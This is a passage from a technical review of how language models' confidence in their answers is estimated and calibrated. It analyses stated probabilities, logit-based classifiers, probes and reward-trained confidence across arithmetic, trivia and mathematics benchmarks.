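| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

On both sets, the MSE for words was between the MSE for numbers and the MSE for the indirect logit, and closer to the latter. On Multi-answer, words scored 7.0 points higher than numbers and 4.7 points lower than the indirect logit. On Multiply-divide, words scored 2.8 points lower than numbers and 1.0 point higher than the indirect logit.

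The coarser scale explains some of the difference between words and numbers. Reading both as weighted averages reduced the gap on Multi-answer from 7.0 to 4.5. But it cannot explain why words did better than numbers on Multiply-divide. Random variation between training runs is another possible explanation, but the paper reports neither repeated runs nor error bars.

Lin and colleagues say that words and numbers performed similarly, citing a high correlation between the two versions' errors across the Multiply-divide sub-tasks. The correlation shows that both versions tended to have larger errors on the same sub-tasks, but not that their errors were similar in size. If the main comparison had used words, the stated probability would have led by less on Multi-answer and nearly tied on Multiply-divide.

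### Training on multiplication and division instead

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues swapped the training set with one of the test sets. They trained on Multiply-divide, where GPT-3 was right 18% of the time, and tested on Add-subtract and Multi-answer.

| Method | Add-subtract MSE | Add-subtract MAD | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
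| Stated word | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Indirect logit | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| Answer logit, untrained | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Constant baseline | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |

The same algebra, applied to the constant baseline as an independent check, gives accuracies of 26% for Add-subtract, 57% for Multi-answer and 18% for Multiply-divide, all within one percentage point of the earlier results.

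Every method except the constant beat the known-accuracy baseline of 19.4 on Add-subtract. The three trained scores had MSEs within a point of each other. The untrained answer logit had the lowest MSE, as it did on the other set where each question has a single right answer.

On Multi-answer every trained score got worse. The paper attributes this to the new training labels, which contained very few probabilities above 50%, although such probabilities were appropriate for most Multi-answer tasks. The stated number was especially vulnerable because the fine-tuned model seemed to write only numbers that had been labels in training. Its MSE rose from 22.0 to 36.3. The paper describes this as reasonable generalisation that outperforms the other setups, but the stated number's MSE was only 1.1 points better than the untrained answer logit's, and its MAD was worse. Always answering 50% would have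 done much better than either the stated number or the untrained logit.

The indirect logit became worse than the constant baseline on both measures, but the limit on its error after recalibration is 43.9 − 24.9 = 19.0, about the same as with the original training set. Training on harder questions seems to have lowered the scores without removing their information about which answers were right. If the scores were too low in every bin, their average fell from 0.19 to about 0.07.

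Transfer between Add-subtract and Multiply-divide, which differ by 8.5 points in accuracy, depended on the direction. The indirect logit had a MAD of 7.1 when trained on the easier set and tested on the harder one, and 15.0 in the opposite direction. The stated number did better from harder to easier, with a MAD of 9.9, compared with 19.0 from easier to harder.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) later found an asymmetry in recalibration like that of the indirect logit. Mappings fitted on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K improved calibration on the harder GSMHard for both a Llama and a Qwen model, but mappings fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. Testing a trained score in only one direction can therefore be misleading about how well it transfers, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that which direction works better can differ between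 methods.

The stated number had a lower MSE than the indirect logit in three of the four combinations of training and test set, although one of these differences was only 0.3. The stated word also had a lower MSE than the indirect logit in three combinations, and a lower MSE than the stated number in three. The strong result for numbers on Multi-answer after Add-subtract training is the exception among these comparisons and the paper's main result.

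### Did the indirect logit overfit?

Lin and colleagues suggest that the indirect logit did worse on Multi-answer because it was "more difficult to avoid overfitting given our setup". The difficulty came from how they decided when to stop training.

Training for the stated number ended after about 2,700 examples, when its MSE against the actual outcomes on the training questions stopped improving. The same check would not work for the indirect logit, because the actual outcomes were its labels. Its loss and its MSE on the training questions can both keep falling as the model memorises individual answers. The indirect logit was therefore trained on all of the roughly 10,000 examples, about four times as many.

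This difference came from the two training setups and was not inherent in the methods. In both setups, new addition and subtraction questions would have shown when to stop training. A program could have written and graded them, and the only significant cost would have been running GPT-3 to answer and score them.

It is also unclear how much early stopping helped the stated number. The paper shows the stated number's calibration after different amounts of training and reports that training beyond about 2,700 examples did not improve generalisation. If the extra examples made little difference, early stopping gave the stated number little advantage, but if they made its results worse, they may have done the same to the indirect logit's. The most useful missing result is the indirect logit's score after 2,700 examples.

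The results on Multiply-divide are evidence against overfitting to individual training examples. A classifier that had mostly memorised sums should do badly on any new question, but the indirect logit had the best MAD of any method there, at 7.1. Training also used each example only once, which limits memorisation but doesn't rule it out.

The model could instead have learned that about 74% of answers in the training set are wrong. This would do little harm on Multiply-divide, where 82% are wrong, but a lot on Multi-answer, where only 42% are. It would also explain why the reversed experiment, which had even lower training accuracy, produced a worse score on Multi-answer. "Overfitting" is an imprecise term for this problem, because testing on new addition and subtraction questions would not reveal it. If this is the main cause, correcting for the new base rate should undo much of the harm.

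But Multi-answer changes the type of question as well as the base rate, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. A cleaner test would use a subset of the Multi-answer questions, chosen so that GPT-3 was right 26% of the time, as in training. If the indirect logit were well calibrated on that subset, the base rate would be the likely cause of its failure on the full set. If its probabilities were still far too low, the new concepts or the multiple right answers would be more likely causes.

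Lin and colleagues say that the stated number also overfitted, with much better calibration on the kind of question used in training. They say it was too low on Multi-answer because those answers were more often right. Both scores shifted in the expected direction, but the indirect logit had the larger error.

### Fifty examples instead of fine-tuning

GPT-3 could also learn to state probabilities from examples in the prompt. For each test question, Lin and colleagues drew between 1 and 50 new examples at random from the training set, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and the percentage label. Using the same examples for every question worked less well because the model tended to copy the confidence in the last example.

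The prompted model's calibration was visibly poor at first. It began to improve at 25 examples, and with 50 it was close to the fine-tuned model's on both test sets. The comparison slightly favours the prompted model because only its scores are weighted averages, but averaging improved the fine-tuned model's MSE by just 0.5.

If 50 examples are enough for most of the improvement, the stated number may depend little on the details of fine-tuning, which matters for the argument about early stopping. The paper has no matching experiment with 50 answers marked True or False in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues' results with 20 examples suggest that such a prompt might also have improved the True/False score.

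### The labels were different too

Even with the same stopping point, the two methods would have learned from different information. If GPT-3 was right 19 times out of 100 on a sub-task, the label for the stated number was "19%", which combines 100 grades and estimates the sub-task's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.04. Each True/False label came from a single grade, which has a standard error of about 0.39 as an estimate of the same accuracy.

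Training for the stated number used only about 25 examples from each sub-task before it stopped, but their labels summarised all 100 grades. The labels also showed which questions the researchers considered to be of the same type, information that was missing from the indirect logit's training. The True/False labels used for the indirect logit recorded whether each particular answer was right, which the percentages did not.

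The labels could therefore explain part of the difference between the results. Percentages by question type teach a model to estimate how hard each type is. True/False labels also reward it for detecting an error in a particular answer, and the clues to such errors may not carry over from sums to prime numbers. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by shuffling the True and False labels within each sub-task. The sub-task above would still have 19 True labels and 81 False ones, but on random answers. The indirect logit could then learn only from the accuracy on each question type, as the stated number did. If its result on Multi-answer improved, the labels would explain part of the difference.

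The experiment therefore compared two methods that differed in output format, labels and stopping rule, so it doesn't show that writing a number generalises better than reading a logit. It does show that GPT-3 could learn to state useful probabilities on a new kind of question, since 22.0 on Multi-answer is better than knowing the overall accuracy alone would allow. It also shows that a True/False score trained on sums could transfer to multiplication and division with good calibration.

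Another reason for caution is that Multi-answer has only 16 sub-tasks, four of which involve naming a number smaller or larger than a given one. Suppose that each sub-task has the same number of questions and that GPT-3 answers every question in one sub-task correctly. A method that gives those answers a probability of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 on them, while one that gives 0.2 has a squared error of 0.64. The difference of 0.63, divided by 16, changes the overall MSE by 3.9 points. Three such sub-tasks could produce the whole 11.7-point gap between the stated number and the indirect logit. Adding question types would reduce this uncertainty, but adding questions of the same types would not. Lin and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with more varied questions and probabilities.

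Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment on the same model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down davinci on 4 January 2024, along with the models that customers had fine-tuned from it. Its recommended replacement, davinci-002, had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. A new version of the experiment would need an open model, which would let researchers choose the loss as well as the examples. They could then train a stated number and a True/False score on the same outcomes.

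## What do trained scores overfit to, and do they transfer to new tasks?

Lin and colleagues attributed the indirect logit's low probabilities on arithmetic questions with several right answers to overfitting, which can mean three different problems. A trained score can memorise the labels of individual examples. It can learn the base rate of correct answers in the training tasks, which makes it too low on easier tasks and too high on harder ones. It can also learn surface signs of difficulty, such as the length of a number, which may be unrelated to correctness on another task.

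| Problem | Where it first appears | AUROC within a task | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels | New questions from the training tasks | May fall | More graded answers, earlier stopping |
| Absorbed base rate | Tasks with a different accuracy | Unchanged | Shifting all scores by the same log-odds |
| Surface signs | Tasks where the signs mean something else | Falls, sometimes to chance | More varied training tasks |

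### Memorising noisy labels

If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts, about three in ten attempts will be labeled "wrong". A classifier that fits every label exactly has overfit to random variation in the sampled answers.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this noise matters for linear probes that see only the question. They normally labelled each question with the share of 100 responses that were right. They retrained the probes on labels from ten responses, which raises the standard error of a label from 0.05 to 0.16 when the true success rate is 50%. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the Brier scores changed by less than 0.001. On trivia, the score rose from 0.110 to 0.112 for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3-7B, but fell from 0.116 to 0.108 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.103 to 0.086 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two improvements are probably chance. With about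 7,500 training questions, the errors in individual labels seem to have largely cancelled out.

Small training sets make overfitting more likely. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes had only 348 training questions. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights, so it could fit 348 labels exactly even if they were random. On new GPQA questions, this probe's scores had a rank correlation of −0.008 with the model's success rates, so they did not separate easy questions from hard ones. Its Brier score was 0.157, worse than the 0.137 of a probe trained only on trivia. Memorisation may not fully explain this, because the test questions came from a different subset of GPQA, and the same training set gave Olmo's probe a correlation of 0.40.

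More training data won't correct a mistake that the grader makes consistently. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the grader marked some correct answers as wrong because the model had written "true" or "false" where the reference was "yes" or "no". It also marked answers as wrong when it couldn't parse them. A probe trained on such labels can learn that answers to true-or-false questions are usually wrong. Testing it on new questions from the same dataset won't expose the error, because the same grader marks them.

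The size of such errors can also depend on the subject. Kapoor and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's grades with human grades on five exam subjects. The accuracy measured with each set of grades differed by 2.3 percentage points in philosophy but by 14.8 in anatomy and in mathematics. The errors of a score trained on GPT-3.5's grades would therefore vary by subject, even if it fitted those grades perfectly.

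### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose that a score $p$ is calibrated on training tasks where a share $a$ of the answers are right. Let $x$ be everything the classifier can see, and let $f$ describe how often right and wrong answers look like $x$. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the answer is right:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{f(x \mid \text{right})}{f(x \mid \text{wrong})}$$

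On a new task, a share $b$ of the answers are right. If right answers there look like right answers in training, and wrong answers look like wrong answers in training, the last factor stays the same. Only the base-rate factor has to change. In log-odds, the corrected score $p'$ is

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{b}{1-b} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

In the arithmetic experiment, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 26% on the training questions to 58% on the questions with several right answers. The odds of a right answer rose from 0.35 to 1.38, so the correction multiplies the odds of every score by 3.93. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so its corrected odds are 3.93, which is a probability of 0.80.

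| Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |

The correction adds the same number, 1.37, to the log-odds of every answer, so it never changes their ranking. This is why a score may have the same AUROC on the new task as on the old one even when it is poorly calibrated there, with all its probabilities far too low.

But this holds only within a task. If a user mixes answers from both tasks, those with an uncorrected score of 0.5 look equally reliable, even though 50% of them are correct on the old task and 80% on the new one. The AUROC for the mixture can therefore fall even though the AUROC on each task has not.

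The correction is a change to the offset, with no change to the slope. Platt scaling can make this change, but temperature scaling can't.

The formula requires the accuracy on the new task. Grading 100 answers estimates an accuracy of 58% with a standard error of 0.05, or about 0.20 in log-odds. The corrected score of 0.80 could then easily fall between 0.76 and 0.83, which is accurate enough for most purposes. A safer way to use those 100 grades is to choose the offset directly, so that the average corrected score equals the new accuracy. This does not require the training base rate, and it gets the average right even if the assumption about $f$ is wrong.

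The base rate probably wasn't the only problem in the arithmetic experiment. The published figures suggest that the indirect logit averaged 0.19 there. If so, the formula could have raised that average to at most 0.48, well below 58%.

### When the signs of difficulty change

The assumption about $f$ fails when a score depends on cues that don't carry over to new tasks. Suppose half of the training questions contain long numbers, and a model gets 10% of those right and 42% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 26%. A classifier that uses only the length of the numbers will give scores of 0.10 and 0.42, which are perfectly calibrated on the training questions.

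Now suppose that the new task also has long numbers in half of its questions, but accuracy is 58% whatever their length.

| Score on the new task | Long numbers | Short numbers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.372 |
| Corrected for the base rate | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.295 |
| Base rate for every answer | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.244 |

The correction helps, but ignoring the classifier would work better. Its AUROC on the new task is 0.5, so no recalibration could make it useful there. Only 19% of the right answers in training involved long numbers, compared with 50% on the new task, so the classifier was trained on a different mix of right answers.

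Kapoor and colleagues tested how much a classifier can learn from the questions alone. They replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original right/wrong labels. The classifier could then learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but not how to recognise a right answer. It did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers with the model frozen, but much worse than a classifier fine-tuned on the real answers. Recognising difficult questions can therefore account for much, but not all, of a trained score's performance.

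P(IK) is predicted from the question alone, so it could reflect which questions a particular model can answer or just which are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| Who answered correctly | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
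| A but not B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B but not A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to questions it could answer itself, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. Each model was then fine-tuned to predict the other's success. B predicted A's results as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's results (0.846 and 0.872). P(IK) evidently learned mostly which questions were difficult for both models.

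P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt, not only on the question's topic. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, although P(IK) training had not included any such articles. On math problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong answer, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

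A stricter test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so difficulty is the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used this test on models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they could still distinguish a right from a wrong attempt at the same question. An AUROC pooled across questions can therefore be high because a probe detects hard questions, and it can also miss information about individual answers.

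### P(IK) on tasks outside its training

The P(IK) experiments of 2022 show these problems in Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter base model. The model is long out of date, but the range of tasks is still informative. Kadavath and colleagues trained one classifier on trivia and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, supplying the missing word in a passage (LAMBADA), and writing Python functions. They trained neither classifier on GSM8K.

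| Test task | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier: trivia only | Brier: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

These figures count a question as known if more than half of the model's 30 sampled answers were right.

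The trivia-trained classifier failed differently on arithmetic and on LAMBADA. On arithmetic it ranked questions even better than on trivia, so its poor Brier score came mostly from the scale of its scores. A function fitted to a few hundred graded questions could probably have corrected that. On LAMBADA it gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Raising all the scores would have removed much of that error, but further rescaling would have helped little because the classifier ranked questions only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.606).

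Training on all four tasks helped everywhere and did not harm the results on trivia. But the four-task classifier had trained on the tasks in four of the five rows, so only GSM8K tests its transfer to a new task. On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 and calibration also improved, but the four-task classifier was overconfident, whereas the trivia-trained classifier had mostly been underconfident.

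A change in the training base rate could explain the reversal. More varied training would have given the classifier better signs of difficulty, but also shifted its estimate of how often the model succeeds to a rate that was wrong for a much harder task. The gain in AUROC may have come from the variety itself, or from the inclusion of arithmetic, which resembles GSM8K more than trivia does.

The Brier scores for GSM8K need some caution because the model got most of these problems wrong. Kadavath and colleagues warn that such questions, which have low P(IK), dominate the score. Always predicting a probability near zero would also have given a good score.

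When trivia was the only training task, larger models generally had higher AUROC on the new tasks. This is encouraging for today's far more capable models, though AUROC measures only how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Calibration also tended to improve with size, but the largest model was still badly calibrated on LAMBADA.

### Frozen probes and fine-tuned classifiers

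P(IK) training changed the whole model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning is necessary for transfer. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by comparing Probe, which left the model frozen, with LoRA and LoRA + Prompt, which fine-tuned it. They trained on about 20,000 questions sampled from 16 datasets and used another 2,000 for temperature scaling. They tested mainly on MMLU exam questions, which were not among the 16 datasets, so even the main results involve some transfer.

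Training improved both ECE and AUROC over the untrained methods. Stated probabilities from untrained models ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained scores but were poorly calibrated, even after temperature scaling. The share of agreeing answers among ten samples was well calibrated but ranked answers poorly.

Training on 1,000 graded answers helped almost as much as training on 20,000. If memorised labels had been the main obstacle, 20 times as many examples would probably have helped much more. The main problem seems to have been the scale of the scores, because penalising large changes to the model's predictions improved calibration far more than ranking.

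Changing the subject of the questions did little harm. The training data contained almost no social science, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on social science exams as on the others. Changing the format did more harm. Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on multiple-choice questions and tested them on the same exam without the options, and vice versa. The classifiers transferred better from open-ended to multiple-choice questions than in the other direction. Probe failed to transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, but LoRA + Prompt transferred well enough to beat a Probe trained on open-ended questions. Much of Probe's weakness therefore came from the limits of what it could read from the frozen model, which better-matched training data would not have removed.

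The hardest test was programming, which was absent from the training data. The models attempted 62 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Their solutions were graded with test cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Untrained True/False: ECE | Untrained True/False: AUROC | LoRA + Prompt: ECE | LoRA + Prompt: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 56.9% | 46.4% | 80.0% |
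| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 66.2% | 21.4% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 47.1% | 56.1% | 70.2% |

Training improved the ranking for all three models by about 19 to 23 percentage points, but it improved calibration for only one. If Llama's fine-tuned score was too high throughout, it averaged about 50% on a task where the model solved 3% of the problems. A score that had learned the model's accuracy on the training questions would be too high on this task, because the model must have done much better on those questions. Temperature scaling on the training datasets could not correct this.

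The sample is small. Llama solved only two problems, so its AUROC of 80.0% depends entirely on where those two solutions ranked. The result for Mistral-7B, which had 17 correct solutions, is more reliable, and Mistral-7B was the only model whose calibration improved.

### Later tests across datasets

Most of the tests from 2025 and 2026 use probes on frozen models. This method transferred worst between formats in the comparison by Kapoor and colleagues. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) trained probes on hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The probes performed much worse on datasets they had not been trained on, for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

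In a broader test for their study of response and capability calibration, Yang and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on all seven, with three models. The datasets covered trivia (TriviaQA), obscure facts (SimpleQA), three levels of mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and AIME competition problems), and two exams (MMLU and GPQA). Like P(IK), the probes saw only the question. The Brier scores compare each prediction with the share of 100 responses that were right.

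The datasets differ greatly in difficulty, so it is easy to see when a probe has learned the base rate of its training dataset. If a probe predicted that base rate for every new question, its Brier score would be the squared gap between the model's accuracies on the training and new datasets, plus the variance of the success rates on the new questions. The table compares that gap with the actual results for gpt-oss-20b, using each dataset's test accuracy as its base rate.

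| Trained on | Tested on | Squared accuracy gap | Brier score | Brier score if trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (4% right) | GSM8K (96%) | 0.844 | 0.853 | 0.029 |
| GSM8K (96%) | SimpleQA (4%) | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.026 |
| TriviaQA (65%) | SimpleQA (4%) | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| TriviaQA (65%) | GSM8K (96%) | 0.094 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

In the top two rows, the probes scored almost exactly as badly as a constant prediction. After training on questions that the model nearly always got wrong, they also predicted failure on GSM8K, where the model nearly always succeeded. The SimpleQA probes for Olmo and Qwen had a milder form of the same problem, with Brier scores of 0.534 and 0.437 on GSM8K, compared with squared gaps above 0.8.

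The trivia-trained probe did far better than a constant prediction on both datasets. It lowered its predictions for obscure facts and raised them for school mathematics. TriviaQA contains many questions the model can answer and many it can't, so a probe can probably learn more from it about how the two differ. When 96% of the training questions have the same outcome, a probe can achieve a low error while learning almost nothing about what makes a question difficult.

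Transfer between related datasets was better on average but not reliable. For Qwen, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.077 on AIME, close to the 0.058 from training on earlier AIME problems. For gpt-oss-20b, the two scores were 0.253 and 0.097. Successful transfer within mathematics also does not always require a shared notion of difficulty. All three models had similar accuracy on MATH and GSM8K, so a probe could transfer between those datasets without adjusting for a large change in the base rate.

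Yang and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together, and conclude that the mixture generally gave the most robust calibration on the training tasks and related ones. The evidence is mixed. The combined probe beat both single-dataset probes on AIME for all three models, but on MATH it was worse than the GSM8K probe for all three, with Brier scores of 0.055 against 0.050 for Olmo, 0.138 against 0.068 for Qwen, and 0.055 against 0.040 for gpt-oss-20b. Training on two very different datasets also lets a probe reduce its error by identifying which dataset a question came from and predicting that dataset's base rate, which doesn't help on a new dataset.

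In the same study, transferred probes can be compared with the probabilities an untrained model states, on the same questions and for the same target. Seven datasets give 42 pairs of different training and test datasets. The stated probability had the lower Brier score in 14 of these pairs for Olmo, 19 for Qwen and 41 for gpt-oss-20b. The transferred probe was therefore better more often for the two smaller models, Olmo and Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, it was better only when trained on trivia and tested on SimpleQA.

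On five of the seven datasets, gpt-oss-20b's stated probability, without any recalibration, had a lower Brier score than even the probes trained on that same dataset. The probes did better only on the two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

The 42 combinations are not independent, since they reuse seven probes and seven sets of stated numbers. The two methods also used different information. The model was prompted to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, while the probe used activations from before the model had written anything. The probe therefore needs much less compute, but this difference may also explain why it did worse on the most capable of the three models.

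Yang and colleagues note that two 2025 papers, one by Cencerrado and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, also found that probes predicting whether a single response was correct had trouble in new domains. As of October 2026, the evidence supports using a probe on the kind of question it was trained on, and sometimes on closely related questions. Fine-tuned classifiers transferred better in the 2024 comparison, but the evidence for them comes from older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

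### Reducing overfitting

Testing a classifier on new questions from its training tasks can show whether it memorised labels, but not whether it learned those tasks' base rate or a misleading sign of difficulty. Results on tasks it has not trained on should therefore guide when to stop training, which layer to read and how strongly to penalise changes. These held-out tasks should include some that are easier than the training tasks and some that are harder. The P(IK) classifier trained on four tasks, for example, was overconfident on GSM8K but might have been underconfident on an easier task.

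The training tasks should also vary in accuracy, with plenty of right and wrong answers within each task. Otherwise the classifier can do well by recognising the task. One way to remove this shortcut, based on the base-rate formula, is to weight the training examples so that right and wrong answers count equally in every task. The training base rate is then 50%, with log-odds of zero, and the correction for a new task is to add the log-odds of the model's accuracy on it. Without that correction, the scores would be wrong on almost every real task, so this approach makes sense only if someone can estimate the model's accuracy on the new task.

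The most direct way to fix poor calibration on a new task is to recalibrate the scores on graded answers from that task. Yang and colleagues did this for untrained scores, fitting isotonic regression to graded questions from each dataset. For Qwen on SimpleQA, this cut the Brier score of their question-only "P(True)" from 0.601 to 0.028 and its ECE from 0.658 to 0.024, but its rank correlation with the actual success rates stayed at −0.06. The recalibrated score matched the model's low overall success rate but still didn't show which questions the model would get right.

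They did not apply the same step to the probes transferred between datasets. Doing so would show how much of the added error came from a wrong base rate. If a new offset from 100 graded questions brought the SimpleQA probe close to the GSM8K probe's results on GSM8K, the transferred probe would need only a small amount of new data. If its error stayed near that of a constant prediction, it would need retraining on questions from the new task.

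## Does training stated probabilities on outcomes make them as good?

In the 2022 arithmetic experiment, the indirect logit was trained on whether each answer was right, while the stated number was trained on GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question. Three papers from 2025 trained stated probabilities directly on outcomes, and each compared the result with a classifier or probe. On familiar tasks the two kinds of score were close, with no consistent winner on calibration. On new tasks the stated probability usually ranked answers better. But in every comparison it had some advantage besides its format, such as extra reasoning or a more thoroughly trained model.

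### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, to answer questions and state its confidence at the same time. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

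$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

The expected reward here is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states exactly $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-p)$ and the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. A reward based only on the accuracy of the stated probability could train a model to give bad answers, because it could score perfectly by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a probability of zero.

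Damani and colleagues trained one model on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question but left out none, one or both of the two it needed, which made some of the 20,000 questions nearly impossible to answer. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correctness alone and scored its answers in several ways. The strongest baseline was a second full copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to predict correctness from the question, the reasoning and the answer, with either cross-entropy or the Brier score as the loss. This classifier was as large as the model whose answers it scored, which is unusual in this literature. They also tested a linear probe on the last layer and the average probability of the answer's tokens.

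The results for the HotpotQA models are below. The new tasks are six other datasets, and the figures for them are averages.

| Score | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: new tasks | Brier: HotpotQA | Brier: new tasks | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Classifier, cross-entropy | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
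| Classifier, Brier loss | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely affected accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, against 63.0% with the correctness reward alone), and its stated confidence was slightly ahead of both classifiers. Always stating a confidence equal to the average accuracy would give a Brier score of about 0.23, and none of these scores is much better. The test questions also came with both of the paragraphs they required, unlike many of the training questions. On held-out questions of the kind used in training, RLCR tied with the two classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.77 and 0.79 and 95% intervals of about 0.05 either way.

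The answer probability ranked HotpotQA answers best, but it was far too high because the model had usually chosen its answer while reasoning. The table contains raw scores, and someone with graded answers could correct much of that error, so the comparison is most relevant to people who can't recalibrate.

On mathematics the classifiers did better than plain RLCR.

| Score | AUROC: mathematics | AUROC: new tasks | Brier: mathematics | Brier: new tasks | ECE: mathematics | ECE: new tasks |
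|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, cross-entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Classifier, Brier loss | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Answer probability | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Stated, RLCR after a warm-up | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

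Damani and colleagues noticed that the analyses RLCR produced for mathematics were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps, so they added a warm-up in which the model first imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. With this warm-up, the model matched the classifiers. But the classifiers had no comparable warm-up, so this result doesn't show that stating a probability works as well as classification when both are trained on outcomes alone.

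The warm-up also lowered accuracy on new tasks to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, a behavior apparently carried over from mathematics. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, although AUROC on new tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

### How solid is the advantage on new tasks?

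After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an average Brier score of 0.21 on new tasks, compared with 0.27 for the cross-entropy classifier.

| New task | Accuracy, correctness reward | Brier: cross-entropy classifier | Brier: Brier-loss classifier | Brier: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
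| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.5% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

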